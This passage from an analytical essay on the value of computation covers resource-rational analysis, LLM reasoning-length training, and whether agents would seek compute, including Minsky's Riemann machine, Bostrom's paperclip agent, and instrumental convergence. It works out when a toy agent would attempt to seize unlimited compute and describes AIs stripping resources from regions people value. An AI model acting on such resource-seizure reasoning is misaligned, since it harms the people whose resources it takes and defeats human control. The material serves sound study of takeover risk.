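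The model also predicts two findings from an older experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson, in which people chose between gambles, sometimes with only 15 seconds to decide. Under time pressure, people concentrated on the payoffs for the most probable outcome. They did the same when one outcome was much more likely than the others, since the rest then mattered less. The model also implies that people who deliberate more than a task rewards will learn to deliberate less, and Lieder and Griffiths report that further experiments confirmed its predictions.

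### When one sample is enough

People often think less than seems sensible. When two options pay off at random, they tend to choose each one about as often as it pays, even though they would win more by always choosing the better one. An agent that imagines a single outcome and acts on it, like the one in Icard's highway example that runs its model only once, would do the same.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) finds that making many quick decisions from very few samples can be the best policy over a long period. Each decision is a little worse, but the agent has time for more of them.

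Suppose the agent keeps facing choices like the one between the highways, and acting on each choice takes 20 units of time, where one unit is the length of one run of its model. With one run per choice, it has a 0.58 chance of winning every 21 units, an average of 0.0276 wins per unit. With three runs, it has a 0.614 chance every 23 units, or 0.0267 wins per unit. With no runs, it has to guess and averages 0.025. One run is the best choice as long as acting takes between about 6 and 33 times as long as a run.

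This result depends on the first sample being informative. It doesn't apply to the original bet on S, where the first step has a 99 per cent chance of revealing nothing and later steps are as useful as the first.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide what to think about when they plan several steps ahead. Participants planned by clicking a mouse, which made each step of their thinking visible. In four experiments, they adapted their planning to the situation roughly as an optimal model predicted, and no single rule of thumb explained their behavior. But they departed from the optimum in systematic ways, which Callaway and colleagues suggest may come from mental limits that researchers haven't identified yet.

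### Resource-rational analysis and its critics

That suggestion may be right, but it is hard to refute, and critics have made the same objection to the whole approach. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the standard of bounded optimality to the human brain. A researcher states the problem that some mental ability solves, then makes assumptions about which basic operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which method gives the best results after accounting for that time and effort, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher can revise the assumptions and try again.

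Lieder and Griffiths think people don't have to do this optimisation themselves, because evolution and learning have already found good, often simple methods for most everyday decisions.

If researchers can choose the penalty for each step of computing after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the bet where S may be impossible to settle, giving up after 55 failures is optimal if the penalty is 0.001 per step. Giving up after 20 failures looks hasty but is optimal if the penalty is about 0.0016, and persisting for 182 looks stubborn but is optimal if it is 0.0001.

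Several of the commentaries published alongside the paper pressed this point. Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that studies of memory, attention, reasoning and language each assume a different kind of cost, which invites "just-so" explanations. They would use the amount of information a mental system can carry as the limit in all four areas. Ma and Woodford noted that some models put a hard limit on a resource, while others let people use more of it at a rising cost. These predict different responses to a change in the environment, so the choice between them needs a justification.

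Davis and Marcus objected more broadly to the claim that people do the best they can within their limits. They argued that the claim is meaningless if any feature of the brain can count as a limit. If only a few features count, everyday life seems to contradict it. People drive drunk and die taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that individual mistakes don't refute the approach, because it concerns how well a mental process works on average across all the situations it is adapted to. Human memory, for example, may have adapted to finding one's way around and dealing with other people rather than memorising ten-digit numbers. This is a fair answer to the examples, but it gives researchers another assumption they can adjust, since nobody knows exactly what environments people adapted to in the past.

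They acknowledge that identifying the mind's limits is the main obstacle, and that their approach has two more adjustable parts than earlier rational models, the available mental resources and the penalty for using them. They answer that researchers must base these assumptions on evidence or test them. They present the approach as a way of finding explanations and don't claim that people are always rational. Some of the work they review found irrational behavior. For instance, people making simple judgments about moving dots gather more evidence than they should before deciding.

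The sorting experiment meets their standard, because Lieder and Griffiths timed each comparison and move in separate pilot studies before predicting anyone's choices. The evidence is weaker when researchers infer the costs from the behaviour they want to explain. Felso, in a dissertation at the University of Tübingen, models each person's planning costs, including a cost for looking further ahead. Planning that looks poor may be optimal given those costs. The model explains people's planning better than simpler models do.

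A fitted cost is more convincing if it also predicts behaviour in a new situation. A cost of 0.0016 per step on S would explain why someone gave up after 20 failures. If that is their cost, they should persist for 69 failures when both prizes double. If they still give up after 20, the explanation is wrong.

### Rewarding a language model for useful reasoning

A language model can also think before it answers, by writing out a chain of reasoning. It produces text in small pieces called tokens. Longer chains often improve the answer but use more computing power.

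De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, took an early step towards training models to make this trade-off. They scored each chain of reasoning with a formula based on the value of computation:

score = log P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, given the question alone) − γ × number of tokens,

where γ is now the price of a token, which they set to 0.1. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the gain before costs is log 4, or 1.39.

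De Sabbata and colleagues tested a method they call RaM on two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote four chains of reasoning for every training question, and they trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. They repeated this five times, using up to 4,096 questions on school science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared RaM with prompting the model to reason step by step, and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on chains that lead to the right answer, however long they are.

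| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled, %) | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Prompting | 34.8 | 262 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| Llama 3B | RaM | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama 8B | Prompting | 56.4 | 254 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| Llama 8B | RaM | 63.5 | 146 |

RaM used 23 per cent fewer tokens than STaR in the smaller model and 32 per cent fewer in the larger one. Compared with prompting, the reductions were 35 and 42 per cent. RaM's accuracy was slightly higher than STaR's, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the models kept their accuracy with less reasoning.

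RaM scores complete chains, which avoids a weakness of the myopic rule. The first hundred tokens of a solution may only set up the problem without bringing the model closer to the right answer. A rule that scored each token separately could stop there, but RaM credits those tokens if the whole chain succeeds.

The score measures information gained, which isn't quite the value of computation, because a model can gain information without improving its decision. For example, reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.99 earns a reward, even though the model would have given that answer anyway.

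### Reasoning too much and too little

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after the likely improvement in its answer no longer justifies the computation, and underthinks when it stops although more reasoning would have been worthwhile. A lower average number of tokens could mean that the model overthinks less, or that it now thinks too little about hard questions. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore separated the easy questions, which a model answered correctly without reasoning, from the hard ones, which it got wrong. The table gives the average reasoning length in tokens. Meta had trained the "instruct" versions to follow instructions.

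| Model | Method | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | STaR | 128 | 195 |
| Llama 3B | RaM | 72 | 145 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | Prompting | 221 | 222 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 130 | 202 |
| Llama 8B | RaM | 89 | 139 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Prompting | 226 | 228 |

The instruct models wrote almost exactly as much about easy questions as about hard ones. Much of the reasoning on easy questions was probably wasted, although some of them may have seemed easy only because of lucky guesses.

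RaM made the smaller model more selective about where it reasoned at length. Compared with STaR, it shortened that model's reasoning by 44 per cent on easy questions and 26 per cent on hard ones. It shortened the larger model's reasoning by 31 per cent on both, so that model was no more selective than with STaR. De Sabbata and colleagues conclude that RaM teaches models to adapt their reasoning to the question, but these figures support that only for the smaller model.

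The larger model may also have started to underthink on unfamiliar material. On a separate test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it used 28 per cent fewer tokens with RaM than with STaR, but its accuracy fell from 40.2 to 36.4 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. The smaller model used 36 per cent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Its cuts were smaller in subjects that need several steps of reasoning, such as physics and engineering, than in subjects that mostly require recalling facts.

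Other research that De Sabbata and colleagues cite suggests that reasoning helps much more with some tasks than others. Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Liu and colleagues found that it can make models worse at some tasks where people also do worse if they stop to think.

In 2025, Arora and Zanette showed that a penalty for length could shorten the mathematical reasoning of models already trained to write long chains of thought. Other methods from that year let the user control the length. This saves computation on questions the user knows are easy, but it leaves the decision about how long to reason to someone who may not know how hard a question is before the model has tried it.

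Newer models can also work as agents, which have to decide what to do next over hundreds of steps. De Sabbata and colleagues haven't tried RaM with agents, where it would need to count tool use as well as tokens. In a more relevant 2026 experiment by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did better when the system put more effort into choosing each next step, so a capable model doesn't necessarily put its effort where it helps most.

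### Learning to stop when nobody knows the answer

In all of these experiments, someone could check whether the thinking had helped, but an agent that gives up on S has no way to check this. Anyone can see whether a list is in order, and De Sabbata and colleagues used only questions with verifiable answers.

If an agent tries to learn when to stop by practising only on older problems that mathematicians have settled, so that it can check its results, it will learn that persistence always succeeds eventually. In the bet where S may be unsettleable, such an agent would expect every step to have a 0.02 chance of success, however many had already failed, and would never give up. Even if something cut off its search after 200 steps, it would get only 0.574 on average, less than the 0.6 it could have had without thinking. It needs to practise on unsettled problems too, but nobody can tell it which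 of those are worth more work.

BMPS doesn't need checked answers, because it scores each decision by the agent's own beliefs. But those beliefs must include accurate probabilities for what each computation will reveal, which an agent working on S doesn't have. BMPS also assumes that enough thinking would bring the agent close to perfect information. Knowing whether S is true stays worth 0.2 however many times the search fails, even when the agent has almost no chance of finding out.

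The weights that BMPS learns on one kind of question can therefore fail on another. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to the myopic value, 0.5 to the value of perfect information and 5 to the price c, which is 0.001. In the version of the bet where each step moves the agent's credence by 0.05, these weights produce the optimal rule, which is to continue until the credence reaches 0 or 1. If S may be unsettleable, the same weights give every step an estimated value of at least 0.095, so the agent searches forever. For that bet, the value of perfect information should get zero weight. Training could find the right weights, but only if the designer already knew how often such questions are unsettleable.

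RaM can't train a model on an open question, because its score requires the correct answer. It also has trouble with questions whose answers are known but which the model can't solve. If none of the model's four attempts makes the correct answer more likely, the shorter ones get better scores, and the model learns to give up quickly. Giving up quickly is right if no amount of reasoning would help, but wrong if the question needs a longer chain of reasoning than any of the four. If the trainers discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, which RaM also allows, the model gets no practice at giving up. The trainers could allow much longer attempts, but they would then have to decide how long the model should keep trying before they count a question as hopeless.

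## When more computing power is worth its price

Up to now the agent could choose how many steps to take, but not how much of a burden each step was. Real agents can often reduce that burden by buying, building or taking more computing power, or compute. Getting compute is then another option at the metalevel, alongside thinking further and acting, and the agent can value it in the same units. It compares how well its best plan of thinking and acting would do with and without the extra compute. The difference is the most it should give up for the compute.

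### A faster computer in the bet on S

In the bet where S has an even chance of being settleable, the agent gives up after 55 failures. If the penalty c of 0.001 per step reflects only the delay in the payoff, a computer twice as fast halves c to 0.0005. The search then adds 0.051 to the 0.6 from B, instead of 0.023, so the faster computer is worth 0.028 to the agent.

In general, if W(c) is what the best search adds at a price of c per step, a computer k times as fast is worth

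W(c/k) − W(c).

| Speed | Price of a step | Failures before giving up | What the search adds | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | |
| Present | 0.001 | 55 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 2 times | 0.0005 | 97 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| 4 times | 0.00025 | 135 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| 8 times | 0.000125 | 170 | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| 16 times | 0.0000625 | 206 | 0.090 | 0.007 |

The search can be worth at most 0.1 on any computer, because the chance that it can ever settle S is only 0.5 and an answer is worth 0.2 on average. The agent already gets 0.023 of this, so unlimited, instant compute would add at most 0.077. If the chance that S is settleable were 0.1, the search would be worth at most 0.02. Doubling the agent's speed would then be worth nothing, because the first step would bring 0.0004 on average, which is less than its price of 0.001 at the current speed or 0.0005 at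 double speed.

Slow agents face a similar problem even when the odds are good. For an agent a quarter as fast as this one, doubling its speed is worthless, but quadrupling it is worth 0.023. If the agent judged each doubling separately, it would reject the first and never reach the second. The myopic rule makes the same mistake with computation steps.

Demand for computing power also grows with the stakes, but how fast depends on whether the penalty for delay grows too. If the prizes and the penalty both grow tenfold, doubling the computer's speed is worth 0.28. If only the prizes grow, doubling the speed adds just 0.06, because the agent already searches for 182 steps on its present computer and collects 0.86 of the 1.0 available.

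Faster hardware also takes time to arrive. Suppose someone offers to build the agent a machine of unlimited speed. If the agent does nothing while it waits, it should wait for at most 77 steps at its present speed, since it loses 0.001 with each step and the machine is worth 0.077. If it keeps working on S in the meantime, it can wait for about 110 steps.

The ceiling limits how much the agent will pay, but not how many computers it will buy. Suppose it can add computers like its own for 0.005 each, and each one adds its full speed. It should buy three. At 0.0005 each it should buy 15, and at 0.00005 about 55, so its total spending falls from 0.015 to less than 0.003. As the price falls further, it should keep buying more, though the gain from each extra computer approaches zero.

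### Minsky's machine

The best-known worry about machines that want compute is how much they would take. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, is said to have suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers, though according to *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, the idea only "possibly originates" with him.

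The machine in the story need not be malicious or reason badly. More compute makes a proof more likely or brings it sooner. Leaving aside the effort of getting matter, an agent that uses it for computing gives up only what else it could have done with it. A person who turned a city into a data centre would lose the city, but a machine that wants only the proof has no other use for it. The machine therefore has nothing to weigh against even a tiny gain, so a low limit on the gain makes no difference.

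Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a version in which an AI seeking a proof converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute, and kills everyone in the process. In one of the two ways he thinks this could happen, the AI wants the proof in order to help people, but acts before it has thought far enough ahead to notice the harm. This would be a failure to compute enough before a decision with very high stakes. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could check how many grams of matter an action would affect, and think much harder about the consequences when the number is large. He also expects that an AI able to rebuild the solar system would be able to notice that people would object, and thinks designers would see many smaller mistakes of this kind in the laboratory first.

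The other way is for designers to make the proof the AI's only goal, which he regards as extraordinarily reckless. The person who asks for a proof wants someone to be able to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. A goal of only producing the proof leaves out both of these preferences.

Even an AI with a task it can finish, which would seem safer than an endless one, may keep using resources to check that it has finished. Yudkowsky notes that once an AI has achieved a goal that no later event can undo, its own continued existence is worthless to it. But the AI also has to know that it has achieved the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are really 32 and that they meet the specifications, then run more and more batches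 of tests. Each batch adds less than the one before, but the agent has no better use for the resources. Bostrom makes the same argument in the eighth chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, which *Superintelligence 12* summarizes for a reading group using an example of ten paperclips.

Bostrom adds that resources would become much easier for an advanced agent to acquire. Once it could build a self-replicating spacecraft, it could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have reason to gather matter elsewhere, because it could use that matter to build computers to work out better ways of using the planet.

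### The last doubt as a value of computation

Bostrom's argument fits the formula for the value of computation. Let ε be the agent's remaining probability that it has got the paperclips wrong, d the chance that a test would reveal the mistake if there is one, and u the value of getting them right. If the agent can repair any fault it finds, one more test is worth

VOC = ε × d × u − c.

Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000, d is one half and u is 1. The first test then has a benefit of 0.0005, and each test that finds nothing roughly halves the doubt. At a price of one millionth per test, the agent stops after 9 tests. Cutting the price by a factor of a million, to one trillionth, adds only 20 tests, so the agent stops after 29.

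The doubt lasts longer if the agent isn't sure that its tests work. A fault in its camera, for example, could spoil every count in the same way. If the agent considers every value of d from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the same value applies to all its tests, it stops after 31 tests at a price of one millionth and after about 31,600 at one trillionth. A low price also gave the agent much more reason to persist when it was searching for a proof of unknown difficulty.

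The agent eventually stops testing unless the price of computing power is exactly zero, in which case it never stops, because ε × d × u stays above zero after any number of clean tests. So the argument depends on whether the price could be zero, or so low that the agent uses up a planet before it stops.

Bostrom states this condition himself, saying that the agent would keep acquiring resources only "if there were no relevant cost". Agents may do better to leave resources alone if they lack the technology to get them easily or if rivals already hold them. Intelligence is also not always worth the resources it uses. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

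Delay also has to be harmless. It is harmless to the paperclip agent, whose paperclips already exist. It harms Minsky's machine if the machine wants the proof soon, because rebuilding a planet takes time that it could spend on the problem. If the machine doesn't care when the proof comes, it no longer has this reason to hold back, and discounting doesn't necessarily restore it. Bostrom points out that an agent which discounts the resources it will gain in the distant future also discounts the resources it will use to send spacecraft to get them, so expansion can remain worthwhile indefinitely.

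Taking resources from other people carries a risk that they will resist. The paperclip agent can gain at most 0.001 by removing its last doubt, so it shouldn't attempt anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the paperclips destroyed. But it wouldn't mind much if someone switched it off, because the paperclips would still be there. The agent in the bet on S has more to gain. Suppose it could seize unlimited compute, with a chance r of failing and ending up with nothing. It should try if

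(1 − r) × 0.7 > 0.623,

which holds for any r below about 0.11. A goal with modest, strictly limited stakes can therefore still justify a rather reckless attempt, if the agent has no other reason to hold back.

The agent also has to care about even the smallest gains. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* propose limiting the agent's computing cycles or energy, or letting it stop at 95 per cent certainty. Any of these would end the testing in the example if the agent really followed it. The commenter who proposed the limits on cycles and certainty adds that Bostrom considers very similar ideas at length and still thinks such an agent would be extremely hard to constrain. The notes themselves mention goals with short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, because both give the agent less reason to invest in infrastructure before working on the problem itself.

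I think the argument shows that a finite task doesn't automatically limit the resources an agent wants. It doesn't show that an agent with a difficult mathematical goal will usually want a planet's worth of matter for computing. An agent would want that much only if it valued almost nothing else, could take the matter with almost no effort or risk, and was willing to wait.

### What the Riemann hypothesis took

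In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Williams recalls this example and notes how far the problem had become a symbol of dangerous AI. The actual proof, in November 2026, required one mathematician and one company's AI model. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used, but it was far less than in Bostrom's example.

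In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the blogger Grey Enlightenment complains that Levent Alpöge didn't say how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. The output gives some idea of the scale, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files and an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller mathematical result, and guesses that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. At the same rates, that would cost $1.3 million or more. Even if this guess is a thousand times too low, the bill would be tiny compared with the resources of a planet.

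The case shows how hard it can be to know beforehand how much compute a problem needs. A machine that started on the problem in 2001 could not have known whether a data centre would be enough, and an agent that can't rule out needing more compute has some reason to get more. The case doesn't test Minsky's prediction about behaviour, because a person was working with the model and neither of them cared only about the proof.

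Earlier in the year, more compute alone might not have helped Claude much with the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a particular line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an attempt in which a member of staff told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

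The successful approach began elsewhere. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a result about a "Stepanov determinant", and the final argument descends from Stepanov's work on a simpler version of the problem. A bigger computer in August might have found the same idea sooner, or it might have spent more time on an approach that didn't work. The agent in the bet on S doesn't have this problem, because each of its steps has the same chance of success as long as S is settleable.

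People then quickly removed most of the remaining doubt. Williams points out that the proof can now be wrong only if several proof-checking programs all have unnoticed bugs. One more checker would reduce the doubt a little further, but mathematicians have better uses for their time, and he expects them to spend the next few months studying how the proof works. Bostrom's agent has no other interests that would give it a reason to stop checking.

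### The price of other open questions

More is known about the cost of the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Researchers had wondered for decades whether the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can, produced by an unreleased AI system.

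The system needed about 88 hours, plus 17 more for a version in Lean. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures of about 130 billion output tokens for this problem and 300 billion for all the problems attempted in the same effort. He calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a different model. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different.

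The $1 million prize for solving the problem would not alone have justified the search at those prices. Willison thinks OpenAI also saw an opportunity to demonstrate the power of its latest model.

OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Such a rumour raises the chance that a search will find something, even though it contains no mathematics. In the bet on S, an agent that gives S a 0.1 chance of being settleable shouldn't search at a price of 0.001 per step. If a rumour raises that chance to 0.9, the search becomes worth 0.114 and the agent should persist through 164 failures. Willison wonders whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

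Some questions have cost far less to answer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. OpenAI has also tried spreading its compute widely, giving a model about 4,000 problems. Williams reports that in October it released 706 significant results at once.

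Spreading computation across many questions makes sense when nobody knows which ones are easy. Suppose each question has an even chance of being settleable and, if it is, its chance of being settled at each step is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Ten steps on a single question will settle it 45 per cent of the time, while one step on each of ten questions will settle 2.5 of them on average. An agent that cares only about S can't spread its effort, so it will often need much more computation to get its answer than is typical for an agent that would accept an answer to any question.

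Published costs also come mainly from searches that succeeded. In its September effort, OpenAI tried every Millennium problem that was still open and used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open until November. Anyone deciding whether to buy compute for a new problem has to allow for searches that end without a solution.

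### More computers or faster ones

The figures for the bet are based on the assumption that an agent with twice as many computers thinks twice as fast. That is true only if it can divide the work. Checking a long list of possible proofs is parallel work, because each computer can take a different part of the list. A chain of reasoning in which every step uses the result of the previous one is serial work, which can't be divided.

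If a fraction f of the work is parallel, N computers finish it faster than one by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

This is Amdahl's law. With f at 0.95, ten computers are 6.9 times as fast as one, a thousand are 19.6 times as fast, and no number of them can be more than 20 times as fast. A 20-fold speed-up raises the value of the search for S to 0.092. If only half the work is parallel, the limit is a factor of two, so unlimited computers would be worth 0.028 to the agent, the same as one computer that is twice as fast.

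An agent with a largely serial problem has little reason to cover a planet with computers. It would gain more from a faster chip or a better method.

The Navier–Stokes search was highly parallel. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) gives the number of agents in its title. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work for a single agent in less than four days. They also exchanged 2.7 million messages, which suggests that they couldn't just split the work into independent parts. Running them in parallel reduced the delay but not the amount of thinking, so an agent that didn't mind waiting could have used one computer for about a hundred years.

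The Riemann proof probably relied on parallel work as well. Grey Enlightenment argues that otherwise nobody could have gone from a draft to a complete Lean version in six weeks. A draft of 250,000 pages is also far too long for a language model to read at once, so some system had to split it into thousands of pieces and track how they depended on one another. This tracking also uses compute, and it needs more as the number of pieces grows.

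### Physical limits and the case for waiting

Physics prevents the price of compute from reaching zero. Erasing one bit of information, the amount in a single binary digit, releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. In deep space, where the temperature is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits.

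A computer can avoid erasing most bits by working reversibly, which means keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer, and then undoing the calculation step by step. But it still has to erase some bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that any civilisation with finite resources can do only a finite number of irreversible computations. They estimate that a supercluster of galaxies could in practice store around 10⁶⁹ bits, which also limits the length of any proof written down there.

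These limits are so high that they hardly affect an agent working on S, but they severely restrict brute-force search. Suppose an agent could turn the whole mass of a supercluster, about 10⁴³ kilograms, into energy, and that checking each candidate proof meant erasing only one bit. At today's temperature it could check about 3 × 10⁸² candidates, enough to cover every string of about 274 bits, or 34 typed characters. The Riemann proof has 17 million lines, so no agent could have found it by trying every possibility.

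The temperature of deep space will fall for about 1.4 trillion years before levelling off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion, so a joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that a civilisation that wants to do as much computation as possible should gather energy early and save it until the universe has cooled. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as a reason why we see no aliens.

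This is the problem of Pollock's ever-improving wine, except that the temperature eventually stops falling. After that, the civilisation gains nothing by waiting and can start to compute. Sandberg and colleagues also mention an earlier possible date, in about 270 billion years, when temperature will no longer be the main source of errors.

Few ordinary agents would wait that long. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, the gain of 10³⁰ amounts to growth of about 5 parts in 100 billion per year. If the value of computation is proportional to its amount, an agent that discounts the future at a higher rate than this, or faces a greater yearly risk of losing its stores, should compute now. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a mature civilisation would have removed most of the risks to its survival, and could pause its own thinking so that the wait seemed to take no time.

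The agent also needs a goal that more computation keeps advancing. In the bet on S, the agent can gain at most 0.077 from 10³⁰ times as much compute, because even unlimited compute would gain it no more than that. Brute-force search benefits almost as little, since the same supercluster at the final temperature would cover strings of about 374 binary digits instead of 274.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for waiting. Landauer's limit makes erasure expensive in warm surroundings if the computer has to release its heat into those surroundings. A civilisation could instead use any two things that are not yet in balance, such as a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure and put the disorder from the computer's memory into the colder body. The number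 of bits this can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from balance, measured by their entropy, or disorder:

(entropy when balanced − entropy now) / ln 2.

The temperature of deep space doesn't appear in this formula, so the civilisation loses nothing by computing today. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that stores of order other than energy could be used for erasure, but assumed that a civilisation would mostly have to make them unless it found them untapped. Bennett and colleagues answer that the present universe is full of such stores.

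They do find a situation in which patience pays. Suppose a civilisation has already brought all its matter to one temperature, and its only remaining resource is the difference between that matter and the colder background. In their model, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x,

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background. If x is 10 the formula gives 6.7, and if the civilisation waits until x is 100 it gives 94.4, about 14 times as much. A civilisation that uses the difference at once, and then every small new difference as the background cools, gets almost nothing beyond the first 6.7.

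Even then it could avoid waiting by building a large insulated container, trapping some of the background radiation inside and using it as another store. It could keep doing this until it controlled all the matter it could reach. Bennett and colleagues therefore think that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter that is already in equilibrium and looks useless. The civilisations that Sandberg and colleagues describe also expand before they go to sleep. The two groups disagree about when to use the resources, but on both accounts an agent that wants as much computation as possible would start collecting them early.

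## Whether agents in general would seek computing power

Unlike these civilisations, most agents want something other than computation, such as profit or a cure for a disease. People often don't know exactly what an AI system wants. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would still pursue many of the same means. Defenders of the thesis usually count computing power as one of these means.

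In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless counteracted. These include drives to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot spends resources on such an improvement once and benefits from it for life, so it should make the improvement as early as it can.

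This argument is much stronger for an agent that expects to make many decisions. In the bet where S may be unsettleable, a computer twice as fast was worth 0.028. An agent that expects a hundred such bets should be willing to give up as much as 2.8 for the same computer.

Bostrom argues that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes better thinking, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these pursuits "drives", since nobody would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although doing so helps most of them get what they want.

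Bostrom qualifies the claim about thinking in several ways. An agent may do better with less intelligence if intelligence uses too many resources, as with the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Not every improvement in reasoning helps, either. An agent that never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit its incoherent credences loses little by having them, and saves the effort of correcting them. Bostrom expects an agent to value better thinking very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

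### Resources in regions the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn the claim about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and the agent always follows the best possible strategy.

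An agent might act in a region whose state makes no difference to its utility in order to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return the energy that went into making them.

Their main theorem says that if a cheap lunch supplies the resources for a strategy that does better elsewhere than anything the agent could do without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided that

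gain elsewhere from the extra resources > Δu,

where Δu is the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states of that region.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit for a unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about a region at all, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit there except perhaps one. If it does care, it leaves at most one 0 there. Either way, anyone living in the region who wanted some particular pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

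The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares more or less acknowledge when they say it will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the idea obvious. It is useful because it shows that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to argue either that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it yielded, or that the agent would care about what it destroyed. Pointing out that the asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth isn't enough, because an agent could take both. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* objects to calling this a proof of instrumental convergence, because proving a claim in a toy model doesn't prove it about the real world, but expects the result to hold in many other models and to matter in practice.

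A more basic limitation is that the model's agent finds the best strategy without any thinking, so it has no use for a computer to think with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave agents with limited reasoning to future work, but suggest that such agents might have extra incentives, including to acquire computing power and to learn logical truths that are hard to compute.

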